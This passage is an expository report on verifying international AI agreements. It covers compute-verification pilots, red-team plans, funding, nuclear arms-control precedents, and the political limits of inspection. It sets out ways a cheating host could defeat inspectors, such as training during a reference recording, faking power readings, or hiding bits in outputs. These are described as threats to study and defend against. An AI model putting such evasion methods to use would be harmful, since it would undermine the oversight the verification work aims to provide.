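He estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, but he is extrapolating from much smaller models. One commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the paper's online version, suggests verifying models in use first. Auditors could examine models after training until methods for verifying training are ready.

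### The two pilots

Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It will combine network taps with DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers while allowing for small rounding differences. Amodo describes the system as a pilot in progress and has not reported any results.

The company is also working on tap design, power analysis and memory wipes. In a memory wipe, the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. If the machine returns them all quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of several hundred chips would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the internal drives. Amodo has run a first experiment, which Cankaya describes as early-stage.

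Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the other pilot. Lucid, a start-up, plans to fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The servers will keep doing their normal work. The equipment is meant to check where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded.

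The institute will run a red team, a group that will try to defeat the equipment by faking power readings, sending hidden network traffic and opening the hardware. The institute will write its own test plan, which Lucid will not see in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. This deals with a weakness of Field Test 34 and the university warhead experiments, whose organisers chose the fakes themselves. A state's intelligence agency would still have more money and time than the institute's red team.

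The project is due to last 18 months. Amodo has described the testbed as already operating, but Lucid's announcement describes the project as just starting, so the figures in it are targets. These include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. Lucid warns that the system is not good enough for a treaty, that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its equipment cannot find undeclared computers.

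The first version relies partly on confidential computing, which Cankaya would not trust between rival states. Lucid argues that its approach combines several kinds of evidence, so a cheater would have to defeat more than one. The approach could be useful sooner for agreements between companies or friendly governments, where both sides might trust what Nvidia says about its chips.

### Measuring power

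A power meter shows only roughly what the chips are doing, so it also reveals less about the host's secrets. At a workshop in May, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp, who were working with the research-training programme MATS, discussed early measurements of this kind. The workshop summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), gives no results for them.

In a separate demonstration, Hausenloy and Li gave an AI system readings of power, temperature, memory and chip activity. The system classified the chips as training or running a model and estimated the model's size, according to Cankaya. A host trying to cheat could disguise its readings, for example by running extra calculations to change its power use. Lucid's red team is supposed to test for this.

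The separate techniques are well ahead of any complete system:

| Technique | Demonstrated so far | Still planned or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Exact arithmetic of one small model | Amodo's rack, larger models, practical speed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | One pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds | Faster proofs for leading models |
| Network taps | Commercial use outside AI | Taps that neither rival can subvert |
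| Memory wipes | Amodo's first experiment | Tests against deliberate evasion |
| Power monitoring | Early measurements and a classification demonstration | Lucid's 10% target, resistance to fraud |
| Complete system under attack | None | Lucid's 18-month project |

Lucid reports that Amodo assesses the field similarly. The algorithms have improved considerably, but work is behind schedule on securing the recomputation computers, making sure that taps are properly installed, and conducting physical audits. Nobody has started attacking a recomputation system to find its faults. These neglected tasks resemble the ones that caused trouble in the 2022 NuDiVe exercise.

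### Workshops and grants

Private organisations have brought most of these people together. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, initiated a workshop in Berkeley, California, where about 40 people spent two days on plans for verifying AI agreements. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* lists participants from the institute, the start-up TamperSec and the AI Futures Project. The participants mostly agreed on what a first working system should contain. They also thought a shortage of money and skilled people was holding the field back, and found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for treaties.

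The May 2026 workshop was larger, with more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two American nonprofits, hosted it on 17 May, alongside a major computer security conference. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for handling the rounding problem in recomputation. Other speakers covered zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and ways to detect tampering.

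The participants spent a lot of time on how to prove which version of a model is running, partly because companies want this for their own reasons. A customer could check that the model it pays for is the one that outside experts tested, and the developer could detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. Commercial demand could fund some of the research even if governments never sign an agreement. But customers would accept much weaker security than a rival state would need, so the harder research would probably still depend on other funders.

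The support available around the time of the workshop came from several organisations:

- The organisers offered quick research grants, without publishing a total.
- Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join an organisation in the field.
- The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help in finding money and staff to carry it out.
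- A group in Cambridge, England, ran a week-long summer programme at which participants could present their ideas to funders.
- Amodo, Lucid and RAND, an American research institute, were hiring people to build prototypes.

Lucid also offers researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish their findings. The space is one equipment cabinet, and AI chips are not guaranteed, according to Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program*. In MATS's *Lucid Computing* stream, Lucid co-founder Kristian Rönn mentors newcomers who design verification methods or try to break them.

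Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million (roughly $20 million) on technical research into AI verification for international agreements, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. By comparison, a single American university consortium can receive $25 million for nuclear research over five years, and the US government's Nuclear Verification programme received more than three times Milton's upper figure in 2025 alone. Milton also counted fewer than a dozen AI verification projects, of which fewer than three had more than five full-time staff.

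These are one company head's estimates, and he does not explain how he reached them. They also depend on what counts as AI verification, since companies and governments spend far more on general computer security, and researchers could reuse some of that work. But the same few names keep appearing, which is consistent with the estimates. Kulp took part in both workshops, and two RAND researchers contributed to Cankaya's study of network taps. Lucid's outside red team is valuable partly because, with so few specialists, qualified reviewers who have not worked with the people under review are hard to find.

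### Demand since July 2026

Interest grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They wanted governments to have the means to agree on a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

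In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues made faster development of verification technology one of seven areas for government action, although they were not convinced that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They looked for policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turned out not to be dangerous. People who disagree about a slowdown can therefore still agree to fund verification research.

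Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much difference verification technology would make. A common reason for refusing to slow AI development is that a rival would continue in secret, and verification addresses that concern directly. But governments currently seem to think the benefits of rapid development outweigh the risks, and the participants did not expect better verification alone to change that. The nuclear record mostly supports this expectation, because governments took up verification research only after they wanted an agreement.

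The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have started talking about AI. China announced an AI dialogue with the United States as a formal outcome of the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, although Washington at first issued no matching statement. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to use a meeting planned for September to gain time for work on keeping AI under control. Axios reported that month that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". Such a dialogue could lead to joint work on verification, but it could also continue for years without producing any.

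Chinese and Western researchers have begun to write about AI verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how to turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. It groups verification methods into three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary.

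Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. This matters because almost all the pilots and workshops so far have been in the United States and Europe, and a Chinese government would have little reason to accept equipment that its own experts had not helped develop. The paper does not commit either government to anything. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

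### Whether governments are paying

It is unclear whether any government has committed money specifically to AI verification research. Lucid's testbed has the clearest link to public funds, because its host is a government-funded institute that will supply the red team. But Lucid does not name the institute or say who is paying for the project, so the government's contribution may be limited to staff and computers it was funding anyway.

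The requests made in the summer of 2026 suggest that there was no large public programme then. The employees' letter and the Institute for Progress both called on the US government to do more. Milton urged the British government to set up a verification team in its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. He suggested that the institute start by reviewing Amodo's pilot and trying to disguise one kind of workload as another, which would require no outside funding. He wrote that the work, if published, would be the first public paper on such systems with a government collaborator.

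He also proposed small government grants, joint experiments with other countries in 2027, and a place for verification on the agenda of that year's AI summit in Geneva. He thought a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. That sum, by his own estimates, could be as much as everyone in the field had spent so far. He acknowledges that Amodo would be an obvious candidate for some of the money.

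## What AI verification agendas took from nuclear programmes

People who want governments to fund AI verification often cite nuclear arms control as evidence that it can work. Baker tested that argument in detail in a 2023 study. He did most of the work as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, but the views are his own.

### Baker's test

Baker reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each, he asked how the parties checked compliance, how often the checks had failed, and what the negotiators had argued about. He then listed the difficulties an AI agreement would probably face. He called a difficulty manageable if governments had adopted a nuclear verification system that worked despite one at least as great. He considered only the training of AI models on large numbers of specialised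 chips, checked through mechanisms built into those chips.

Nuclear arms control offered precedents for dealing with secrecy, one of the difficulties in verifying AI agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as states might have to do with their data centres. Companies might not want inspectors near their chips, but inspectors had stood next to missiles under New START. The host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker's rough calculations suggested that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as the inspections states already accept for civilian nuclear material, or less.

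Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to levels that states had managed before. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable and privacy-preserving ways of checking AI hardware, and governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system whose powers they could extend quickly once they wanted to.

He took the idea of extendable powers from the IAEA's experience in Iraq. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to facilities it had declared to the IAEA. Once this came out, the IAEA began using some powers it already had on paper. Other powers needed ratification by each state, which took years longer.

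The finding depends heavily on the first preparation, because secure and private ways of checking hardware are most of what AI verification researchers are still trying to invent. Baker also took his precedents from different treaties, while an AI agreement would face all the difficulties at once. He found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, but also few known attempts to cheat those systems. Later writers have still taken up his conclusion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes it with its condition, then lists several limits of the comparison.

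### Citations and resemblances

Many ideas in AI verification resemble ideas from nuclear work. Some AI papers cite the nuclear precedent, which at least shows that their authors knew of it. In other cases, the two fields may have independently found similar answers to similar problems.

| Idea | In nuclear work | In AI work | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing every controlled item | IAEA inventories of nuclear material | Inventories of chips and other hardware | Cited |
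| Comparison with a trusted reference | Warhead templates | Recordings of a chip's power supply | Cited |
| Avoiding shared electronics | Long efforts to build a device both sides trust | Separately owned computers | Cited |
| Releasing only a verdict | Information barrier | Sealed audit room | Resemblance |
| Random checks | Opening some copies of a device | Recomputing some records | Resemblance |
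| A large organised programme | Project Vela, Joint Verification Experiment | Calls for similar ambition | Cited as inspiration |
| Joint trials, long-term public funding, role-play, a standing expert group | Several programmes | Few known counterparts | Hardly copied |

The citations in AI verification agendas are mostly to treaties in operation, as in Baker's study. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) drew lessons from the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and an export control arrangement. One lesson was that the United States had rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because the method might expose proprietary information. Research on authenticating warheads is closer to the AI problem but seems to have had less influence.

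The two fields also share some people. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, one of the institutions behind the report by Harack and colleagues, also proposed the Warhead Passport.

### A template for a computer chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that borrows directly from warhead research. Kimpson clamped a probe to a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. In his scheme, an inspector first records the current while the chip does what the host has declared, such as answering requests or sitting idle. The inspector later monitors the current and raises an alarm whenever it looks different from that recording.

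Kimpson tried five ways of hiding forbidden training, such as alternating it with declared work. His program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

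Kimpson compares the reference recording to the template in warhead verification, where the hard part is showing that the reference object is genuine. The program sets its alarm level so that only 5% of the reference recording would exceed it. If the host secretly trains a model during 5% of that recording, the training takes up the whole 5% and raises the alarm level. Kimpson tested this by adding 18 stretches of training to a recording of 340 honest stretches. The program then missed every stretch of the hidden training that was hardest to spot. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspector would have had no sign of a problem. A trial with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault either, because the program still caught more than 99% of it.

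The inspector therefore has to make sure that the host cannot train anything during the recording. The measurement cannot confirm this, just as a radiation detector cannot confirm that the first warhead is real.

Kimpson also borrows the IAEA's idea of an anomaly, treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. The alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, possibly by mistake. The results come from a single chip running a very small model, and the hidden training was not adapted to evade the detector. A host with a national laboratory's help would presumably hide its training better.

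### The audit room and the information barrier

Cankaya's design includes a sealed audit room, where computers recheck the host's records and release only a signed verdict. An information barrier similarly reduces a secret measurement to a green or red light.

The barrier's task is simpler because its rule can be a single number, such as the largest permitted ratio of two isotopes. The audit computers may also have to judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and negotiators would find that rule much harder to write in advance.

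The two designs also differ in whose equipment each side has to trust. With an information barrier, host and inspector depend on the same device, so each has to worry that the other has rigged it. In the audit room, each side relies on its own computer, which Cankaya justifies partly by the nuclear record on shared electronics. This removes part of the dispute over who may take the device home. The inspector's computer can never leave because it will have had access to the host's model, but the inspector built it and so has less need to take it apart afterwards. The host still has to check it for hidden transmitters, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody tampers with it on the host's premises.

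*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same principle to the cables. A passive splitter in the fibre lets the host confirm that only fingerprints of the data reach the inspector. Some parts of the equipment need random numbers, and if either side chose them alone, it could hide a message in them. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

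The information barrier design of 2000 also used optical fibre as a one-way link, but Cankaya and colleagues do not seem to have borrowed the idea from it. They mention nuclear treaties only briefly and take their methods mainly from network security. Unlike a warhead, a data centre has to keep sending answers to its customers. They estimate that, in the worst case, a host with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 million bits a second in those answers, enough to smuggle out a terabyte model in under three days. They hope to prevent most of this leakage by making the calculations exactly repeatable.

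Nuclear researchers have meanwhile continued to remove electronics that the other side might distrust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a neutron measurement that sorts and counts signals with no digital logic or software in their path. AI researchers can't remove these, because repeating an AI calculation requires a digital computer, so they divide the ownership of the computers instead.

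Nuclear and AI verification research each took zero-knowledge methods from cryptography. Experiments in nuclear verification show how hard these methods are to apply to a physical object.

A cruder option is to let inspectors read the host's code. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this raises privacy and security concerns but needs little new research, so more access can make up for immature technology. In 1967, Field Test 34 measured how much classified information greater access exposed in nuclear inspections.

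### What a clean sample proves

Random sampling also appears in both fields. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches a scheme in which network taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. The British and Norwegian researchers had used random selection to check copies of a device. The arithmetic is ordinary statistics, so researchers in neither field needed to learn it from the other.

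Suppose an inspector audits *n* randomly chosen records and finds no violations. If a share *p* of all records breaks the rules, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* clean audits the inspector can say, with 95% confidence, that the violating share is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 audits.

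This holds only for records that the inspector could have picked. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and hides another 10,000 in a building with no network taps. The hidden chips produce no records, so an audit can never select them, however many audits there are. All 300 audits could find no violations while about 9% of the country's chips did nothing but forbidden work.

Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared computers out of their design and treat them as a separate problem. The IAEA's inspections in Iraq had the same gap because they concentrated on declared sites. Baker proposes closing it for AI by adapting nuclear material accounting, with several layers of checks to detect attempts to move chips to undeclared sites or run them there.

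### Appeals to Vela and the test ban

Some organisations cite nuclear programmes as models for how to organise the research. Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as inspiration and calls for the same ambition in AI, but it borrows less from how they were organised. Vela had a single government sponsor, while AI verification depends on small grants and start-ups. The Joint Verification Experiment needed two rival governments willing to test each other's methods. Amodo also credits verification technology with enabling extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons. This gives the technology too much credit, because better seismology did little to hasten the test ban.

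Another proposal is for countries without leading AI companies to take charge. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that Australia is well placed because it has no leading company to favour and no advanced programme that could exploit a rival's secrets. It recalls that in 1996 a single state could block the test ban treaty in Geneva, because decisions there required consensus, until Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities.

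That episode shows that a country without nuclear weapons can rescue a treaty text, but the research behind the treaty's monitoring system was already well advanced. Sweden is a closer precedent because it proposed the Group of Scientific Experts twenty years earlier. The Lowy Institute article concedes that China would probably not see an American ally as neutral. The argument about secrets also contradicts nuclear experience, where inspectors from non-nuclear states made secrecy harder to maintain because the law forbade them to learn how a weapon works.

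The article proposes that the Australian government fund a research programme that its nuclear safeguards office and AI Safety Institute would plan together. Data centre operators could volunteer to host trials. The institute has A$29.9 million over four years but no explicit mandate for verification.

### Twenty-four safeguards tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, made the most methodical attempt to borrow from an existing inspectorate. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme and looked for an AI equivalent of each, both for developing models and for computing hardware. She then considered how hard each would be technically, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three examples show how her ratings worked:

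| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, scientific papers and other open sources | Public database on AI models and hardware | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Extra disclosures by AI companies | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low |

The ratings depend largely on whose consent each tool needs. Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, whereas the hardware lists would need an international body with the power to demand them. The database is therefore the easiest tool to copy, but it also verifies the least by itself. The IAEA uses public information mainly to test what states declare and what inspectors measure, and a public AI database would have few declarations to test. It could still reveal a large data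 centre that nobody had declared. Krawec leaves aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", so a government or research group could adopt one tool without supporting the rest.

### What AI researchers have hardly copied

Joint trials by rivals have no obvious AI counterpart, although some may be taking place in private. The nearest thing seems to be the paper by Shih and colleagues, which has both Chinese and Western authors. The American and Chinese governments have made less progress. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said of American technology, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

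VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides would also work out how to share methods for testing advanced systems. It adds that an emergency mechanism discussed in September was not yet working. Sharing test methods would give specialists from both countries a common technical task, but a test of how dangerous a model is cannot show which model a data centre is running. The lack of a joint trial is not very surprising, since the Joint Verification Experiment took place 14 years after the signing of the treaty it served.

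Long-term public funding is also scarce, though Lucid's testbed at a government-funded institute is a partial exception. Governments do fund related work. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, and its American counterpart has $15 million a year, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The British budget alone is more than four times what Milton thinks has been spent worldwide on technical research into AI verification. But both bodies mainly test models, and funding that work will not necessarily produce a network tap that China would accept.

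AI verification also seems to lack full role-play exercises. Lucid's red team will attack the equipment, but that will not show how a host and an inspector behave when they disagree about access or when a recomputed answer fails to match the record. In the 2022 NuDiVe exercise, a misunderstanding about a laptop caused more trouble than the detectors did. An AI exercise could use an ordinary data centre and an openly available model, so no company would have to risk its secrets.

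The field also has no clear equivalent of the Group of Scientific Experts, whose government-nominated members met for two decades. The recent workshops brought specialists together for a day or two at a time. A standing group could start by agreeing on what a host should record about each calculation, which is similar to the routine technical work the seismologists did.

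## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI breaks down

AI researchers could copy joint trials, role-play and standing expert groups regardless of what they were inspecting. Nuclear inspection methods are harder to copy because warheads and AI models are so different. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some experts see the analogy as a distraction from designing rules that fit AI. He thinks a broader look at arms control reveals both useful and irrelevant parallels.

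### A warhead and a file

A warhead is in one place at a time, so inspectors can seal it, follow it and subtract it from the total once it is dismantled. An AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy perfectly without moving the original or breaking its seals. If a host deletes a forbidden model in front of an inspector, the inspector knows only that one copy is gone. A stored model also gives off nothing that inspectors could detect, whereas plutonium gives off radiation wherever it is.

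The chain of custody, which the International Partnership considered the most ready part of nuclear verification, is therefore of little use for models. Researchers have to find ways to check computations as they run. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that if inspectors detect forbidden training only after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

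*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, whereas no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by the arrangement of its warheads. The lack of such a measurement for AI is a serious problem for an agreement that bans dangerous models, but less so for one that only requires inspectors to establish which model a data centre ran.

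Advocates can reply that a model can only run on physical chips, which inspectors can count and whose power use they can measure. Nuclear arms control also restricted material and missiles rather than trying to erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, which people can copy too. This reply works better for training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips, than for using one, because a hidden copy could serve a small group of people on a few machines.

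### Plutonium and chips

Plutonium has few uses outside weapons and reactors, whereas a single data centre may train commercial models, answer customers' requests, analyse intelligence and do military work. It can also switch from permitted to forbidden work very quickly, without new equipment.

Inspectors would therefore learn much more than they needed. Daley notes that while checking the size of a training run, they might find out how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. This makes it more important for researchers to separate the answer inspectors need from the surrounding information. The IAEA's methods for civilian nuclear material would not be enough, because they assume that the surrounding information is less sensitive.

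Nuclear technology, like AI, has civilian uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the CIA concluded in 1957 that a country with a large civilian programme needed little further investment to start a weapons programme. Governments accepted inspections anyway. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they didn't mention any risk to secrets outside the nuclear industry. Vaynman and Volpe use the nuclear example in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to argue that civilian uses do not by themselves rule out arms control.

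### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Vaynman and Volpe consider two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If it is widely used, close access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. A widely used technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart falls into what they call a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to detect cheating reveals too much to be acceptable.

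They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed over time, so they ended up with 29 cases:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology. Agreements in 2 of 2 cases | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Agreements in 16 of 16 cases |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in 3 of 6 cases | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970. An agreement in 1 of 5 cases |

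The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The perfect record for warships and similar technologies is a little inflated because it includes three cases in which the victors of a war imposed limits on the losers.

Anti-satellite weapons show how the dead zone works. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other American military and civilian space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

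Vaynman and Volpe argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with the evidence of its purpose hidden in the code. A government that let a rival read that code could expose other weapons and products. They predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

That is a forecast, since AI was not one of their 24 technologies. It might not have qualified, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as enabling many other capabilities. They acknowledge that no agreement limits the technologies they left out, but also that governments had little to gain from limiting them. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly finds that no international agreement has restricted automation, despite its military uses since the Second World War. Neither record is much evidence about a technology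 that governments might have strong reasons to limit.

If an agreement limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Verification would then be more like it was for warships and aircraft, where governments reached agreements by relying on their own intelligence or restricting what inspectors could see. Daley places large data centres somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological weapon. But a limit on all large training runs would also hold back civilian AI, which governments want to protect.

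Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict what others do with AI instead of what they build. The American think tank CNAS (2022) similarly thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but limits on particular uses were possible. Inspectors would need less access to verify limits on use, because the effects of a forbidden act are often visible. But other countries could respond only after the damage was done, so this approach would not suit an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe.

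### Companies as hosts

Governments developed nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control, while private companies lead in AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules. A government that signed an AI agreement would make promises about equipment it doesn't own and work it may not fully understand.

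AI verification research needs different participants from nuclear verification research. Daley expects AI companies, cloud providers, chip makers, export control authorities and intelligence agencies to carry out most of an agreement, each with its own secrets and incentives. A device that satisfies two governments might still fail if a company refuses to put it on its network. McNamara adds that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the scientists who worked on government nuclear programmes, which could make their advice harder to trust.

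In work on warheads, the host was always a government, so AI researchers might learn more about dealing with companies from inspections in the chemical and commercial nuclear industries. Many companies make or use chemicals that could go into weapons, and they pressed the negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. Governments still agreed on intrusive inspections, with limits that addressed the companies' concerns. IAEA inspectors also work in commercial nuclear plants.

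Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its members did not. They say that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. If they are right, a treaty that relied on national law would favour China. That is a good reason to reject a treaty with weak verification, but it does not show that strong verification is impossible.

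### A limit that loosens by itself

Since the 1970s, the IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as its "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. Critics have long called this figure too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. But the amount needed for a bomb is not expected to halve every year, as the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability might.

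In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated that the computing needed to train an AI model of a given quality had halved roughly every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This reduction came from better algorithms and doesn't include any gains from better chips.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody changes the limit for three years. At the middle estimate, the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model would halve 4.5 times in those 36 months, falling by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. A run at the limit would then produce a model that would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations when the treaty was signed. The last column applies the same change to the 8-kilogram figure.

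| Computing needed halves every | Gain in three years | New limit needed to exclude the same models | If plutonium had changed as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.3 kilograms |
| 8 months | 23 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations | 350 grams |
| 5 months | 147 times | 6.8 × 10²³ operations | 54 grams |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. That would be a 64-fold improvement over three years, which falls between the middle and fast cases. Epoch's estimate is based on how well models predicted text, and it may not hold for newer methods or under a treaty. Progress could be slower if companies could no longer test ideas in very large training runs. But Daley points out that some models gain new abilities by doing more calculation while they answer, which a limit on training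 would not cover.

Equipment that researchers build for a few enormous data centres may later have to work in many smaller ones. Researchers also have less time than the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades on the test ban network. Daley thinks an AI version would need short cycles of testing and revision.

Baker suggests updating the limit as algorithms improve so that it continues to cover high-risk development. A treaty could schedule reductions in advance, but the table shows how badly negotiators might misjudge the rate of improvement. If the two sides waited for evidence instead, they would have to agree on each reduction, and every reduction would bring more companies under inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. This would address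 the algorithmic progress that makes reductions necessary, but research on algorithms can be done with far fewer chips than a leading model needs, so inspectors would have much more difficulty finding it.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that these problems feed each other, so a solution to one can make another worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. They could continue to develop AI but would have warning of each other's progress. The trouble would develop roughly like this:

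1. China fears that American analysts will learn too much from its records, so it provides only summaries.
2. The summaries leave Washington less certain that China has declared everything.
3. American officials and politicians use the uncertainty to demand stronger verification.
4. Stronger verification requires more access, which makes China more afraid of spying.

The same could happen with the countries reversed. Better AI can speed up the cycle, because a system that finds hidden training in a set of records can also find other information in them. A series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected side also has to worry about what a rival's future systems could extract from records it hands over today.

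Nuclear researchers have already encountered something like this last problem. American weapons scientists reportedly learned more from the published spectrum of the *Slava*'s warhead than the physicists who had recorded it thought possible. Much of the rest of Daley's argument combines Coe and Vaynman's work on the dangers of inspection with Gallagher's on domestic politics, both of which he cites. He adds an explanation of how the two might reinforce each other and why AI could speed this up.

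He doesn't show that the cycle has to continue until an agreement becomes impossible. An inspected country might give up a little more information, and the other side might decide that this was enough. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the INF Treaty, although both had worried about what inspectors would see. Whether the same is possible for AI depends on how much information leaks for each gain in certainty, which researchers can measure.

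Daley's proposals are mostly about making those measurements. He wants the inspected side to be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore everything else. Researchers should test what someone could infer from repeated queries, or from combining the results with satellite images and other sources. They should also agree on methods of attack in advance, disclose who funds the tests, and have others repeat the tests. Opponents could still call an agreement inadequate, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal was close.

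### Rivals who expect a finish line

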